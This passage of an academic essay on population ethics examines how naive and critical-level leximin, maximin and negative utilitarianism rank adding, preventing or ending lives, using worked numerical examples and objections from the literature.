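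Naive leximin also stops births in Hurka's example, and counting all of history makes it more restrictive. Under this rule, adding anyone worse off than the best-off person on the list makes the outcome worse, so a child born today would have to match the best life in history. Bossert's maximin is much less restrictive, because a birth makes the outcome worse only if the child would be worse off than everyone before.

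Because naive leximin treats ending a life differently from preventing one, much also depends on when a life begins. Just before Ana's life begins, removing her raises the minimum from 2 to 6. Just afterwards, killing her leaves a life with lifetime welfare close to 0 on the list, so the minimum falls from 2 to about 0. A planner who follows naive leximin therefore has a strong reason to prevent her existence and, a moment later, a strong reason to keep her alive. Whatever one thinks about when life begins, it is hard to believe that the value of her absence reverses so abruptly.

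### The influence of the long dead

If everyone stays on the list, choices made today can depend on lives that ended long ago. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, after Derek Parfit's example of the ancient Egyptians, although Tarsney and colleagues trace it to an earlier paper by Jeff McMahan.

Blackorby and colleagues use Euclid to show that average utilitarianism can make a present choice depend on the welfare of someone long dead. A parent can spend resources on a disabled child, giving the parent welfare 6 and the child 5. Or the parent can have a second child and spend the resources on that child, giving the parent 6, the disabled child 0 and the second child 6. If Euclid's lifetime welfare was 4, average utilitarianism favours helping the disabled child, with an average of 5 against 4. If it was −10, average utilitarianism favours having the second child, with an average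 of 1/2 against 1/3. Naive leximin favours helping the disabled child whatever Euclid's welfare was, but it fails a different test.

In *Temporal Consistency*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2013) examine a requirement that past welfare should not affect the ranking of two outcomes with a common past. The requirement avoids the bad advice about killing, but together with some standard axioms it leads to the repugnant conclusion, and they think avoiding that advice doesn't justify accepting this conclusion. The requirement also conflicts with the reason for counting whole lives. Ana's 1.5 units are in the past, but they belong to a life that may continue, and they help determine how badly off she is.

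A more limited requirement is independence of the utilities of the dead, where "utilities" means lifetime welfare. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*, state it for a fixed population. It applies to people whose lives are over before some date in both outcomes, with the same lifetime welfare, birth date and length of life in each. Everyone else is born on or after that date. Let $d$ and $d'$ be two possible welfare lists for the dead, and let $x$ and $y$ be lists for the people born later. Then:

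$$(d, x) \succsim (d, y) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad (d', x) \succsim (d', y).$$

When the population can change, $x$ and $y$ may have different lengths. The axiom doesn't allow a planner to kill Ana and then disregard her, because her life is over in only one outcome.

Leximin satisfies this axiom when the population is fixed, since inserting the same numbers into two lists of equal length never changes which list ranks higher. Maximin violates it, because it ranks 10 above 6 for a living person if a dead person had 20, but ranks them equally if the dead person had 1.

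Naive leximin violates the axiom once the population can change. Suppose one living person has lifetime welfare 8, and we can add a person with 9. Someone else died before either was born.

- If the dead person had 3, we compare (3, 8) with (3, 8, 9). The lists agree on both shared positions. Zuber's tie-breaker fills the shorter list to (3, 8, 8), so the addition is an improvement.
- If the dead person had 10, we compare (8, 10) with (8, 9, 10). The second position falls from 10 to 9, so the addition makes things worse.

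The new person's life is the same in both cases, and so is the existing person's. Without a tie-breaker, the rule still violates the axiom, because it gives no verdict on the addition in one case and counts it as worse in the other. Ranking the shorter list higher in every tie would satisfy the axiom, but only because the rule would then reject all additions.

The problem is difficult to confine to the long dead, even if a defender of naive leximin might tolerate a small influence from them as a special case. If birth dates don't matter in themselves, moving an unaffected living person's whole life into the distant past doesn't change the ranking. Blackorby and colleagues use this kind of step, with some other axioms, to extend independence from the dead to everyone with the same welfare in both outcomes. Existence independence goes further and makes the ranking independent of how many such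 people there are.

Tarsney and colleagues reach a similar view by arguing that an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child had no more reason to consider how the Egyptians across the Atlantic were doing than we have now. There is also a practical problem, because a planner can hardly find out how well everyone in history fared. In *Leximin population ethics*, Blackorby and colleagues use independence of the utilities of the dead and Hammond equity to characterize critical-level leximin. Under this principle, the dead person's welfare makes no difference to whether we should welcome the person at 9.

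## Critical-level leximin

Critical-level leximin gives Ana's empty place to an imaginary person. Blackorby and colleagues set out the rule in *Leximin population ethics*. Every imaginary person has the same lifetime welfare, $c$, known as the critical level. Adding a real person at this level, with no effect on anyone else, makes an outcome neither better nor worse. To compare two populations:

1. Count the people in each.
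2. If one has fewer people, add imaginary people at $c$ until the numbers match.
3. Sort both lists from lowest to highest and apply ordinary leximin.

Kamaga restates the rule as a formula. Suppose $x$ has $n$ people and $y$ has $m$, with $n \geq m$, and let $\succ_L$ mean "better under ordinary leximin". Then:

$$x \succ y \iff x \succ_L (y, \underbrace{c, \dots, c}_{n-m}) \qquad\qquad y \succ x \iff (y, \underbrace{c, \dots, c}_{n-m}) \succ_L x$$

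The two are equally good if the lists are identical after filling and sorting.

Ana, Ben and Cy have welfare 2, 6 and 10, and the world without Ana is (6, 10). If $c$ is 0, (6, 10) becomes (0, 6, 10), which is worse than (2, 6, 10). If $c$ is 4, it becomes (4, 6, 10), which is better. Ana's life is worth living in both cases, so whether the world is better without her depends entirely on $c$.

The imaginary person can protect Ana because step 3 sorts real and imaginary people together, which Zuber's tie-breaker for naive leximin does not do. *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber, 2014) uses the name "critical-level leximin" for a different rule, suggested by Arrhenius. That rule puts $c$ at the end of the shorter list instead of sorting it in, so it ranks (6, 10) above (2, 6, 10) whatever $c$ is.

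Filling also lets us rank the empty world without a convention about the minimum of an empty list, if we use the same $c$ there. When compared with a world of three people, the empty world becomes $(c, c, c)$. If $c = 0$, it ranks below any world in which everyone's life is worth living.

### Lives above and below c

Let $x$ be the list of everyone else's welfare, and let $a$ be the welfare that one further person would have. Preventing this person's life leaves $x$, which the rule fills up to $(x, c)$. So we compare $(x, a)$ with $(x, c)$. These lists have the same length and differ in one entry, and by strong Pareto the list with the higher entry is better. Therefore:

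- If $a > c$, preventing the life makes things worse.
- If $a = c$, it changes nothing.
- If $a < c$, it makes things better.

The comparison does not depend on anyone else's welfare. With $c$ at 4, the stepwise removals that are improvements under naive leximin stop after Ana, because Ben's welfare of 6 is above $c$. With $c$ at 0, no one is removed.

The critical level does not affect the ranking when someone ends a life, because the same people are on both lists. With $c$ at 4, the best outcome is that Ana never exists, the second best is that she lives out her life, and the worst is that someone kills her.

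The abrupt reversal at the start of Ana's life also remains with $c$ at 4, because her place is worth 4 before her life begins and close to 0 if she dies just after it begins. Setting $c$ to 0 removes the reversal, since her place is then worth about 0 either way. But the rule then treats not conceiving Ana as about as bad as killing her at the start of her life, which is hard to accept if, as Blackorby and colleagues hold, a person who never exists can't lose anything.

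### The axioms behind the rule

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson prove in a 2005 book that critical-level leximin is the only way of ranking finite populations that satisfies five axioms. Kamaga extends the result to infinite sequences of generations. For finite populations, the axioms contribute the following:

- Strong Pareto makes the ranking respond to every gain in welfare. Without it, we could rank all outcomes as equally good and still satisfy the other four axioms.
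- Anonymity stops the ranking from favouring particular people, and it lets us reorder lists in the proof.
- Existence of a critical level requires that, for at least one population, there is some welfare level at which adding a person leaves the outcome equally good. This excludes the rule that a larger population is always better, with leximin deciding only between populations of the same size.
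- Existence independence requires that people who exist with the same welfare in both outcomes do not affect the ranking. In symbols, $(x, z) \succsim (y, z)$ if and only if $x \succsim y$, where $x$ and $y$ may have different lengths.
- Hammond equity gives priority to the worse-off. Without it, we could use critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts $c$ from each person's welfare and adds up the results.

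By Hammond's theorem, strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond equity already imply leximin for populations of equal size. The other two axioms extend it to different sizes. The third axiom assumes a critical level for only one population, which seems far too little. But suppose that $(v, c) \sim v$ for some population $v$, and take any other population $x$:

1. By existence independence, we can add $x$ to both sides, so $(v, c, x) \sim (v, x)$.
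2. By anonymity, we can reorder both lists, so $(x, c, v) \sim (x, v)$.
3. By existence independence, we can remove $v$ from both sides, so $(x, c) \sim x$.

The same $c$ is therefore the critical level for every population. Adding people at $c$ never changes how good an outcome is, so we can compare outcomes with different numbers of people by adding people at $c$ to the smaller population until the numbers match.

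Naive leximin with Zuber's tie-breaker satisfies every axiom on the list except existence independence. Its critical levels differ from one population to another. The critical level is 6 for (2, 6) and 10 for (2, 6, 10), because adding someone is neutral only if they are exactly as well off as the best-off person. Ana's existence makes the world worse only because Ben and Cy are better off, and existence independence rules out this kind of dependence.

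An earlier attempt to ignore unaffected people crossed out the welfare levels that two lists share, which produced a cycle among (2), (1, 3, 3) and (3). Critical-level leximin also permits crossing out, but it avoids the cycle because it first fills the shorter lists with the critical level $c$. If $c$ is 0, the three worlds become (0, 0, 2), (1, 3, 3) and (0, 0, 3), so (1, 3, 3) is best and (2) is worst.

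Blackorby and colleagues argue for existence independence in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* with a story about a small group that leaves Earth and, after several generations in space, settles on a distant planet. The settlers lose contact with Earth, and neither group can affect the other. When the settlers face an important decision, it seems odd that the right answer could depend on how many people live on Earth. Under existence independence, they can leave Earth out of the calculation.

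A weaker axiom would let the settlers ignore how well people on Earth are doing, but not how many there are. Someone who thinks the total number of people who ever live matters morally might prefer it. This axiom would allow the critical level to vary, but Arlegi, Ballester and colleagues find in *Variable population egalitarian ethics and the critical-level* that leximin becomes intransitive if the critical level varies in a strictly monotonic way.

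Blackorby and colleagues' 1996 proof uses independence of the utilities of the dead where the later proof uses existence independence. The former is easier to accept at first sight because it covers only people whose lives are already over. But it isn't a special argument for leximin, since *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) uses the same axiom to characterize a family of rules that includes critical-level utilitarianism. Similarly, replacing Hammond equity with a continuity axiom in Kamaga's results leads to the utilitarian family.

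So a reader who doubts Hammond equity can keep the imaginary people and give up leximin. Critical-level utilitarianism gives the same verdict on Ana as critical-level leximin, since removing her lowers the total from 18 to 16 when $c$ is 0 and raises it from 6 to 8 when $c$ is 4. Whether removing her counts as an improvement depends on the critical level, and giving priority to the worst-off doesn't change the result.

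### Choosing c

The axioms guarantee a single critical level but don't determine its value. Kamaga narrows the choice by testing the rule against further principles. The results concern infinite sequences of generations, but similar short arguments work for finite populations.

If $c$ is 0, four people at 0.1 are better than three people at 100. Adding an imaginary person at 0 to the smaller population gives (0, 100, 100, 100), which has the lower minimum. In the same way, any number of people at 100 is worse than a population with one more person in which everyone is at 0.1, which is the repugnant conclusion. The same is true if $c$ is negative. If $c$ is 4, the three people at 100 rank above any number of people at 0.1, because every imaginary person is at 4. Avoiding the repugnant conclusion therefore requires a positive $c$.

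But a positive $c$ violates the mere addition principle. With $c$ at 4, adding a person at 2 makes the world worse, even if the person's life is worth living and nobody else is affected. This is Ana's case in reverse.

A negative $c$ is much harder to defend. If $c$ is −2, adding a person at −1 counts as an improvement. Two people at −1 also rank above one person at 2, because the single person's list becomes (−2, 2). Kamaga shows that every population of lives worth living ranks above every population of lives below the neutral level only if $c$ is at least 0. Together, these results give:

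| | $c$ below 0 | $c$ at 0 | $c$ above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies mere addition | yes | yes | no |
| Avoids the repugnant conclusion | no | no | yes |
| Ranks lives worth living above lives that are not | no | yes | yes |
| Effect of preventing Ana's life | worse | worse | better if $c$ is above 2 |

Leximin has an advantage over utilitarianism in the third row. Blackorby and colleagues give an example in which critical-level utilitarianism with $c$ at 30 ranks one person at −30 above four people at 10, because the totals are −60 and −80 after subtracting $c$ for each person. Critical-level leximin ranks the four people higher, because the first population becomes (−30, 30, 30, 30) and its minimum is below 10. A utilitarian who wants a positive $c$ has to accept that some population of terrible lives is better than some population of good ones, while a defender of leximin does not.

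A very small positive $c$ would avoid the repugnant conclusion in the strict sense, but this achieves little. With $c$ at 0.01, a billion people at 100 still rank below a billion and one people at 0.02. Asheim and Zuber observe that in the utilitarian version, if lives "barely worth living" cover a range of welfare levels, $c$ must be at least as high as the top of that range. The same is true of leximin. If the range goes up to 3, $c$ must be at least 3, and preventing Ana's life counts as an improvement.

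Even a very small positive $c$ changes the result in Blackorby and colleagues' example of a parent who can either help a disabled child or have a second child. Leaving out Euclid, the outcomes are (5, 6) and (0, 6, 6). With $c$ at 0, the first becomes (0, 5, 6), so the lowest numbers tie and the second-lowest, 5 and 6, favour having another child. The rule then leaves the disabled child at 0, although it was meant to help the worst-off. With any positive $c$, the minimum of the first list is above 0, so helping the disabled child is better. Classical utilitarianism also favours having the second child, and Blackorby and colleagues report that this conflicts with many people's moral intuitions.

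### The incentive turned round

Zuber objects that critical-level leximin has the opposite fault to naive leximin. It ranks any population with excellent lives below a population that has one more person and in which everyone is barely above $c$.

When $c$ is 0, critical-level leximin ranks four people at 0.1 above Ana, Ben and Cy at (2, 6, 10). The smaller population becomes (0, 2, 6, 10), and its lowest level, 0, is below 0.1. Three people lose almost everything that made their lives good so that one more person can have a life barely worth living. Critical-level utilitarianism with the same $c$ also allows larger numbers to make up for lower welfare, but it takes more than 180 people at 0.1 to outweigh a total of 18, compared with four under leximin.

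Asheim and Zuber state that, for a positive $c$, if everyone within each population has the same welfare and that welfare is above $c$, the larger population is always better, however small the difference in numbers and however large the difference in welfare. With $c$ at 4, a billion people at 100 rank below a billion and one people at 4.1. Raising $c$ therefore doesn't remove the incentive to create people at others' expense, though it limits how far everyone's welfare can fall.

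The effect on population policy is large. Suppose a planner divides 100 units of a good equally. Each person needs 1 unit to reach the neutral level, and every further unit raises lifetime welfare by 1. Bossert's maximin recommends one person at 99. Critical-level leximin recommends the largest population that keeps everyone above $c$:

- With $c$ at 0, the best choice is 99 people at about 0.01.
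- With $c$ at 4, it is 19 people at about 4.3.

Concern for the worst-off is part of the cause. Asheim and Zuber solve a similar problem for critical-level utilitarianism with extra weight on gains to worse-off people. In the example with $c$ at 4, one moderate degree of extra weight leads to 10 people at 9. As the weight increases without limit, the best level of welfare falls towards $c$. More concern for the worst-off lowers everyone's welfare here because the worst-off "person" in the smaller population is an imaginary one at 4, and creating a real person above 4 counts as helping them.

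This seems to me the main weakness of the rule. Leximin is attractive because the worst-off person has the strongest claim to help. The lowest number in (0, 2, 6, 10) belongs to nobody, yet leximin gives it priority over Ana's claim to keep her 2 units. The disabled child loses to the second child for the same reason. The imaginary people are useful for comparing lists of different lengths, but leximin then gives them the priority that its defenders wanted for real people.

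### The case for a positive critical level

Defenders of a positive $c$ can reply that the repugnant conclusion is repugnant because the lives in the larger population are so poor. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, describe the conclusion as allowing mass poverty to substitute for quality of life. If $c$ is the welfare of a decent life, larger numbers can make up for lower quality only when everyone's life is better than decent. A population of a billion and one people slightly above that level might not seem repugnant.

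The problem with this reply is that no value of $c$ gives both of the verdicts most people would want, namely that preventing Ana's life is a loss and that four people at 2 are not better than three people at 100. Preventing a life makes things worse only if its level is above $c$, but four people at any level above $c$ rank above three people at 100. So if $c$ is low enough for preventing Ana's life to count as a loss, four people at 2 are better than three people at 100. If we avoid that ranking by setting $c$ at 2 or higher, preventing her life either changes nothing or makes things better.

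Blackorby and colleagues make another argument, this one for critical-level utilitarianism. In practice only the best available outcome matters, and if some available outcome has average welfare above $c$, the best one does too. Troubling comparisons between populations with averages below $c$ then never determine the choice. A similar point holds for critical-level leximin. If it is possible to give everyone more than $c$, any outcome in which someone is below $c$ is worse. With $c$ at 4, a planner who could raise Ana to 4.1 by lowering Ben to 5 and Cy to 9 would do so, because (4.1, 5, 9) is better than (4, 6, 10). The rule would therefore favour preventing Ana's life only if it were impossible to lift her above 4 while keeping Ben and Cy above 4. This improves on naive leximin, which would still rank (6, 10) above (4.1, 5, 9). But it is little help to people in places without the resources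 to lift everyone above $c$, and one life that stays below $c$ can also change how the rule ranks whole futures.

Some critics of mere addition appeal to equality. Zuber notes that adding a person with low welfare to an otherwise well-off population may increase inequality and so might not be an improvement. This could explain why adding Ana to Ben and Cy is bad, but it doesn't support a fixed critical level. With $c$ at 4, adding a third person at 2 to (2, 2) also makes things worse, even though all three would be equal. Adding a person at 5 to (100, 100) makes things better, even though inequality increases.

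The main argument for a positive $c$ is that it avoids the repugnant conclusion. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that every plausible way of ranking populations implies some instance of that conclusion, so avoiding it should not guide our choice between them. If they are right, the case for setting $c$ at 0 becomes much stronger. Setting $c$ at 0 satisfies mere addition, protects everyone whose life is worth living and doesn't require us to justify a further number. But it still gives the wrong answer about the disabled child and ranks four people at 0.1 above (2, 6, 10). Someone can find those results unacceptable without thinking that a theory must avoid every version of the repugnant conclusion.

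Bossert and colleagues recount Broome's objection to critical-level utilitarianism, that a single critical level is difficult to identify and justify. Blackorby and Donaldson responded by replacing the single level with an interval. When two populations have different sizes, one is at least as good as the other only if it is at least as good for every critical level in the interval. If one population is better at some levels and worse at others, the rule doesn't rank the two. This fits the intuition, which Broome describes, that adding a person is very often ethically neutral over a range of welfare levels.

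We can do the same with leximin. Let the interval run from 0 to 4. Preventing Ana's life is worse if $c$ is 0 and better if $c$ is 4, so it is neither better nor worse overall, and there is no longer an incentive to remove her. However, the rule may leave more outcomes unranked than we would like. Suppose that preventing her life would also leave Ben and Cy 1 unit worse off each, at (5, 9). With $c$ at 0 we get (0, 5, 9), which is worse than (2, 6, 10), and with $c$ at 4 we get (4, 5, 9), which is better. The rule still doesn't rank the two outcomes, even though preventing Ana's life now harms both of the other people and benefits nobody.

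## What critical-level leximin still recommends

Under critical-level leximin, adding one person makes the world better if that person's welfare is above $c$ and worse if it is below. But most choices that affect births add many people, a few of whom will do badly. So we also need to know how the rule ranks adding a few people below $c$ along with many above it.

### One life against a whole future

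Suppose that each person alive today will have the same lifetime welfare whether or not they have children. If they do, eight billion people will be born with welfare 50 and one with welfare $c-1$, where $c$ is well below 50. If they don't, nobody else will ever live. Let $e$ be the list of existing people's welfare levels.

1. With births, the list is $(e, c-1, 50, \dots, 50)$.
2. Without births, there are eight billion and one fewer people, so we add that many imaginary people and get $(e, c, c, \dots, c)$.
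3. By existence independence, we can drop $e$ from both lists, which leaves $(c-1, 50, \dots, 50)$ and $(c, c, \dots, c)$.
4. The lowest numbers are now $c-1$ and $c$, so the world without births is better.

The ranking doesn't depend on how many good lives there are, how good they are, or how far the one unlucky person falls below $c$. If we replaced the eight billion people at 50 with a trillion people at 1,000, and put the unlucky person at $c-0.001$, the world without births would still be better.

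If $c$ is 4, the unlucky person is at 3 and has a life worth living. If $c$ is 0, the person is at −1, so their life is bad, though it may be only slightly worse than a life without any experiences.

Many people in the past must have had lives below $c$. Under Bossert's maximin, adding another such life would therefore be harmless, as long as someone earlier was even worse off. Existence independence rules out this comparison. We wanted the axiom so that the lives of the ancient Egyptians would not affect whether to have children, and it also stops their misery from making a new bad life matter less.

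A large future will almost certainly contain a life below $c$. If each life independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of falling below $c$, the chance that none of eight billion lives did so would be about 1 in 3,000. The real chance for each life is surely higher than one in a billion. If $c$ is positive, a baby who dies painlessly an hour after birth is below it, because such a short life has lifetime welfare close to 0. If $c$ is 0, a life must be bad on the whole to fall below it, but some children live only a short time and are in pain for most of it. A planner can sometimes raise the worst-off above $c$ by taking from the others, but not when a child has a disease that nobody can treat.

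Leximin ranks outcomes, not gambles, so an uncertain planner needs a further rule. A rule that ignores very small risks doesn't help much. A planner who ignored every chance below one in a million would welcome each couple's child when considered separately, but would still rank having the whole generation below having no children.

### Snobbery and despotism

Tarsney and Thomas state the same result for critical-level leximin in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020). Adding one person slightly below the critical level makes things worse, no matter how many people above it we add at the same time.

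They use it to derive what they call the Snobbish Conclusion for a different rule, geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism. This rule adds up welfare but gives each person's welfare a smaller weight than that of the next worse-off person. When enough other people exist either way, it ranks additions much as critical-level leximin does with $c$ set at the welfare level of the best-off of them.

According to the Snobbish Conclusion, if one person in a group has an arbitrarily good life and everyone else in it has an even better one, adding the group would make some possible existing population worse. The people in that population are on average far worse off than anyone in the group, and the best-off of them are only slightly better off than the group's worst-off member. Tarsney and Thomas call this crazy. They could understand it if adding people were always bad, or if the newcomers lowered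 the average or increased inequality, but none of these explains the result.

Critical-level leximin with a fixed $c$ is less restrictive than this about adding well-off people. If $c$ is 4, adding someone at 50 never makes the world worse, however well off the existing people are. But adding someone at 3 does, and no number of additional people at 50 can make up for it.

Critical-level leximin avoids the "Despotism of the Worst-Off" in Subramanian's version, where everybody is above the critical level. On this conclusion, the welfare of a group's worst-off member determines whether we should add the group or a single person. Suppose the critical level $c$ is 4 and the choice is between one person at 10 and a group at (9, 100, 100). We fill the first list to (4, 4, 10), and its lowest level, 4, is below the group's lowest, 9, so adding the group is better.

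Subramanian reaches critical-level leximin by starting from critical-level utilitarianism and steadily increasing its aversion to inequality. In one example, 1,000 people are at 1.1 times the critical level. With a moderate aversion to inequality, it takes about 91 people with immense welfare to outweigh them. With a stronger aversion it takes about 615, and the number approaches 1,000 as the aversion grows without limit. Subramanian identifies this limit with maximin, applied to each group of newcomers separately. But in the limit every life above the critical level counts for almost the same amount, so a larger group outweighs a single person even if the group's worst-off member is slightly worse off than that person.

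The despotism returns below the critical level. Suppose $c$ is 4 and we can add either one person at 3, or eight billion people at 50 and one person at 2.9. Under critical-level leximin, adding only the person at 3 is better because the lowest numbers are 3 and 2.9, and adding nobody is better still.

### Can one life be that important?

Some people think that adding even one sufficiently tortured life makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives are added with it. Mogensen (2022) examines this view in *The weight of suffering*, under the name lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. Critical-level leximin implies this view for any value of $c$, because a sufficiently tortured life is always below $c$.

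Mogensen derives the view from two claims about value:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- For any number of good lives, there is some number of slightly bad lives that would outweigh them.

The argument also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that people who are the same in both populations don't affect it. Suppose one tortured life were at least as good as some number $k$ of slightly bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be at least as good as $2k$ slightly bad lives, three at least as good as $3k$, and so on. This contradicts the claim about tortured lives, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Take any number of good lives, and enough slightly bad lives to outweigh them. The tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad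 lives, so it outweighs the good lives too.

Critical-level leximin satisfies all of these assumptions. But they support its conclusion only for lives of torture, and the rule implies the same conclusion for a life at −0.001 when $c$ is 0. So someone can accept every step of Mogensen's argument and still think that eight billion good lives justify one slightly bad life.

It is also unclear how much intuitive support there is, even in the case of torture. Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in a filthy cellar. A few citizens leave when they learn of this, and many readers sympathize with them. Mogensen thinks readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child, since walking away does her no good. Suppose instead that she lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her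 misery, although helping her would destroy that happiness. Mogensen doesn't have the same reaction to this case. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports the opposite intuition about a very similar one.

Critical-level leximin ranks an empty city above Omelas even if the child is only slightly unhappy on the whole. With $c$ at 4, it does so even if her life is worth living.

### What the better-off can lose

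The other remaining problem, which does not involve births, is that leximin accepts a large loss to Cy for a tiny gain to Ana, as in the transplant case. If a treatment would raise Ana's lifetime welfare from 2 to 2.1 but shorten Cy's life and lower his lifetime welfare from 10 to 3, leximin ranks (2.1, 3, 6) above (2, 6, 10).

None of the repairs changes this, because Cy's lifetime welfare already includes his loss of 7, and any extension of leximin to changing populations has to give the same ranking as leximin when the population stays the same.

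Ana's gain of 0.1 could justify much larger losses. Cy is safe only if the treatment would leave him at or below Ana's original level of 2, so his protection weakens as his life goes on. A newborn who has had almost no welfare yet is safe, because killing the child would create a new minimum close to 0, but an adult who has already had 3 is not safe. If eight billion people have each had at least 3 so far, leximin ranks killing all of them tomorrow as an improvement, as long as it raises Ana to 2.1 and lowers nobody below that level.

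Tarsney and Thomas use smaller numbers to make a similar point. Leximin ranks two people at 99 above one person at 98 and another at 1,000. One person loses 901 units of welfare so that another, already at 98, can gain 1. When Ana is at 2, we may feel that her claim is special because she is badly off. That reason doesn't apply to someone at 98, yet leximin still gives the worse-off person absolute priority.

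### The comparison with negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimize suffering, faces a well-known objection of this kind. R. N. Smart raised it in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) against Karl Popper's proposal that we should aim at the least avoidable suffering for all. In his example, a ruler has a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If people live on, they will certainly suffer at least a little, so a negative utilitarian ruler has a duty to use the weapon, which Smart considered wicked.

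Popper also held that we should resist tyranny and tolerate the tolerant, and a ruler who used the weapon might violate both principles. Smart answered that these principles matter mostly because tyranny and intolerance cause misery in the long run, which they could not do if everybody died.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who published it in Swedish in 1955. Hedenius directed it against his own view that some evils are so bad that no goods can counterbalance them. His view is closer to critical-level leximin than Popper's proposal is, since it doesn't include the claim that only suffering matters.

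Here is how negative utilitarianism and critical-level leximin, with $c$ at 0, rank four changes:

| Change | Negative utilitarianism | Critical-level leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing all births, if one future person would be at −1 and everyone else at 50 | better | better |
| Preventing all births, if every future person would have toothache but be at 50 | better | worse |
| Killing everyone painlessly, if their remaining years would be good on the whole and nobody would be born later | better | worse |
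| Slightly relieving the worst-off person, if a million better-off people would suffer much more | worse | better |

Critical-level leximin and negative utilitarianism both rank an empty future above one with eight billion good lives and one bad one, because neither lets good lives compensate for a bad life. Within a single life, leximin does allow happy years to make up for a toothache, so a person who has both can still have a welfare level of 50, whereas negative utilitarianism counts only the toothache.

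The theories also differ about killing. Knutsson describes a version of the objection in which the world has become a paradise with only a little mild suffering left. Negative utilitarianism still implies that it would be right to kill everyone there painlessly. Critical-level leximin doesn't imply this if every life in the paradise is above $c$.

However, one bad future life is enough to change the leximin ranking. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy are the only people alive and have so far had 1.5, 5 and 7. If they live on, they will reach 2, 6 and 10, and their descendants will be eight billion people at 50 and one at −1. If someone kills all three now, the lowest number on the filled list is 0, which is higher than −1, so leximin ranks killing them above letting them live on and have descendants. Preventing the births without killing anyone ranks higher still, because Ana, Ben and Cy would keep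 the rest of their lives. A negative utilitarian would rank killing them highest, since it also ends any suffering they have left.

Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism by arguing that its rivals have similar problems. Suppose we could kill everyone in a paradise without any suffering and replace them with beings who have slightly more welfare in total. Traditional utilitarianism, which maximizes total welfare, implies that this would be right. Knutsson expects that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse-off, implies this too.

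Critical-level leximin is more open to this argument than traditional utilitarianism is. Suppose that killing Ana, Ben and Cy is the only way to make room for one new person at 0.1. With $c$ at 0, we compare (0.1, 1.5, 5, 7) if they are killed with (0, 2, 6, 10) if they are not, and the killing ranks higher. Traditional utilitarianism ranks it lower, because total welfare falls from 18 to 13.6. Raising $c$ to 4 protects Ana, but the rule still favours killing Ben and Cy to make room for someone at 4.1. Counting whole lives was supposed to protect people with good lives from being killed, but filling the empty place with an imaginary person at $c$ removes that protection when the victims' lifetime welfare would stay above $c$ even if they were killed.

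Another reply is that killing everyone would rarely have the best results in practice. Knutsson mentions that wild animals might suffer more if humans died out, and that new beings that suffer could evolve if all sentient life on Earth died. This might stop a leximin planner from recommending extinction, because a single later life worse than every life that extinction prevented would reverse the ranking. But this would be a strange reason to keep humanity going, since the eight billion good lives would still have no influence on the decision.

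We could also change what we mean by welfare. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry 2023) revises negative utilitarianism to avoid a duty to end all sentient life, basing value on needs instead of pleasure and pain. For leximin, a new measure of welfare would help only if it put everybody in the future at or above $c$.

### Lowering the critical level

Mogensen considers a more promising reply to the objection about extinction. It can seem a "virtual certainty" that someone in the future will have a life bad enough to outweigh all the good ones. But we could set the threshold for such a life at suffering so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever endure it.

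For critical-level leximin, this means making $c$ very negative. With $c$ at −50, the future with eight billion people at 50 and one at −1 is better than no future, since every imaginary person is at −50. A person at −51 would still make the future worse than no future, but we can at least hope that there won't be one.

The objection to a negative $c$ gets stronger as $c$ falls. With $c$ at −50, creating a person at −49 makes the world better, and eight billion people at 100 rank below eight billion and one people at −49. A planner would have to lower everyone from 100 to −49 if that were the only way to add one more person at −49. This is much worse than the original incentive to remove the worst-off.

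Using an interval of critical levels, as Blackorby and Donaldson propose, avoids the worst of this. Suppose the interval runs from −50 to 4. The future with one person at −1 is better than having no future if $c$ is −50 and worse if $c$ is 4, so the rule doesn't rank the two. That removes the incentive to prevent all births, but it also gives us no reason to welcome eight billion good lives. The rule also doesn't rank creating a person at −49, for no benefit to anyone, as worse than not creating them. If one future person would be at −51, having no future is better at every level in the interval, so the rule still recommends it.

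The problem is that critical-level leximin uses the same level, $c$, to separate good additions from bad ones and to give lives below it absolute priority over lives above it. On the view that Mogensen discusses, these are different levels, so a life can be a bad addition without being so bad that nothing could outweigh it.

### Separating the threshold from the critical level

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, propose a family of rules with a separate number for each job. They start from sufficientarianism, the view that what matters most is whether people have enough. A threshold $\theta$ marks the lifetime welfare that counts as enough, and a critical level $\alpha$ plays the same role as $c$ when we add a person. For a list $x$, we calculate two sums:

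$$L(x) = \sum_{x_i < \theta} \left[g(x_i) - \delta\right] \qquad\qquad H(x) = \sum_{x_i \geq \theta} \left[g(x_i) - g(\alpha)\right]$$

The function $g$ rises with welfare on each side of the threshold and can give more weight to gains for the worse-off. The constant $\delta$ is high enough that everyone below the threshold contributes a negative number to $L$. The outcome with the higher $L$ is better, and $H$ matters only if the outcomes have equal $L$. *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism* (Kamaga, Cato and Bossert, 2021) studies the special case in which the threshold is also the critical level.

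These rules handle the treatment for Ana much better than leximin does. If $\theta$ is 0, all three people have enough with or without the treatment. In the simplest version, where $g$ leaves welfare above the threshold unchanged, the total is 11.1 with the treatment and 18 without it, so the treatment makes things worse.

The number of people affected also matters below the threshold. Suppose $g(u) = -u^2$ for anyone below 0, and $\delta$ is 0. Raising one person from −10 to −9.9 increases $L$ by 1.99, while lowering ten people from −1 to −2 reduces it by 30. The rule therefore rejects this exchange, whereas leximin accepts it.

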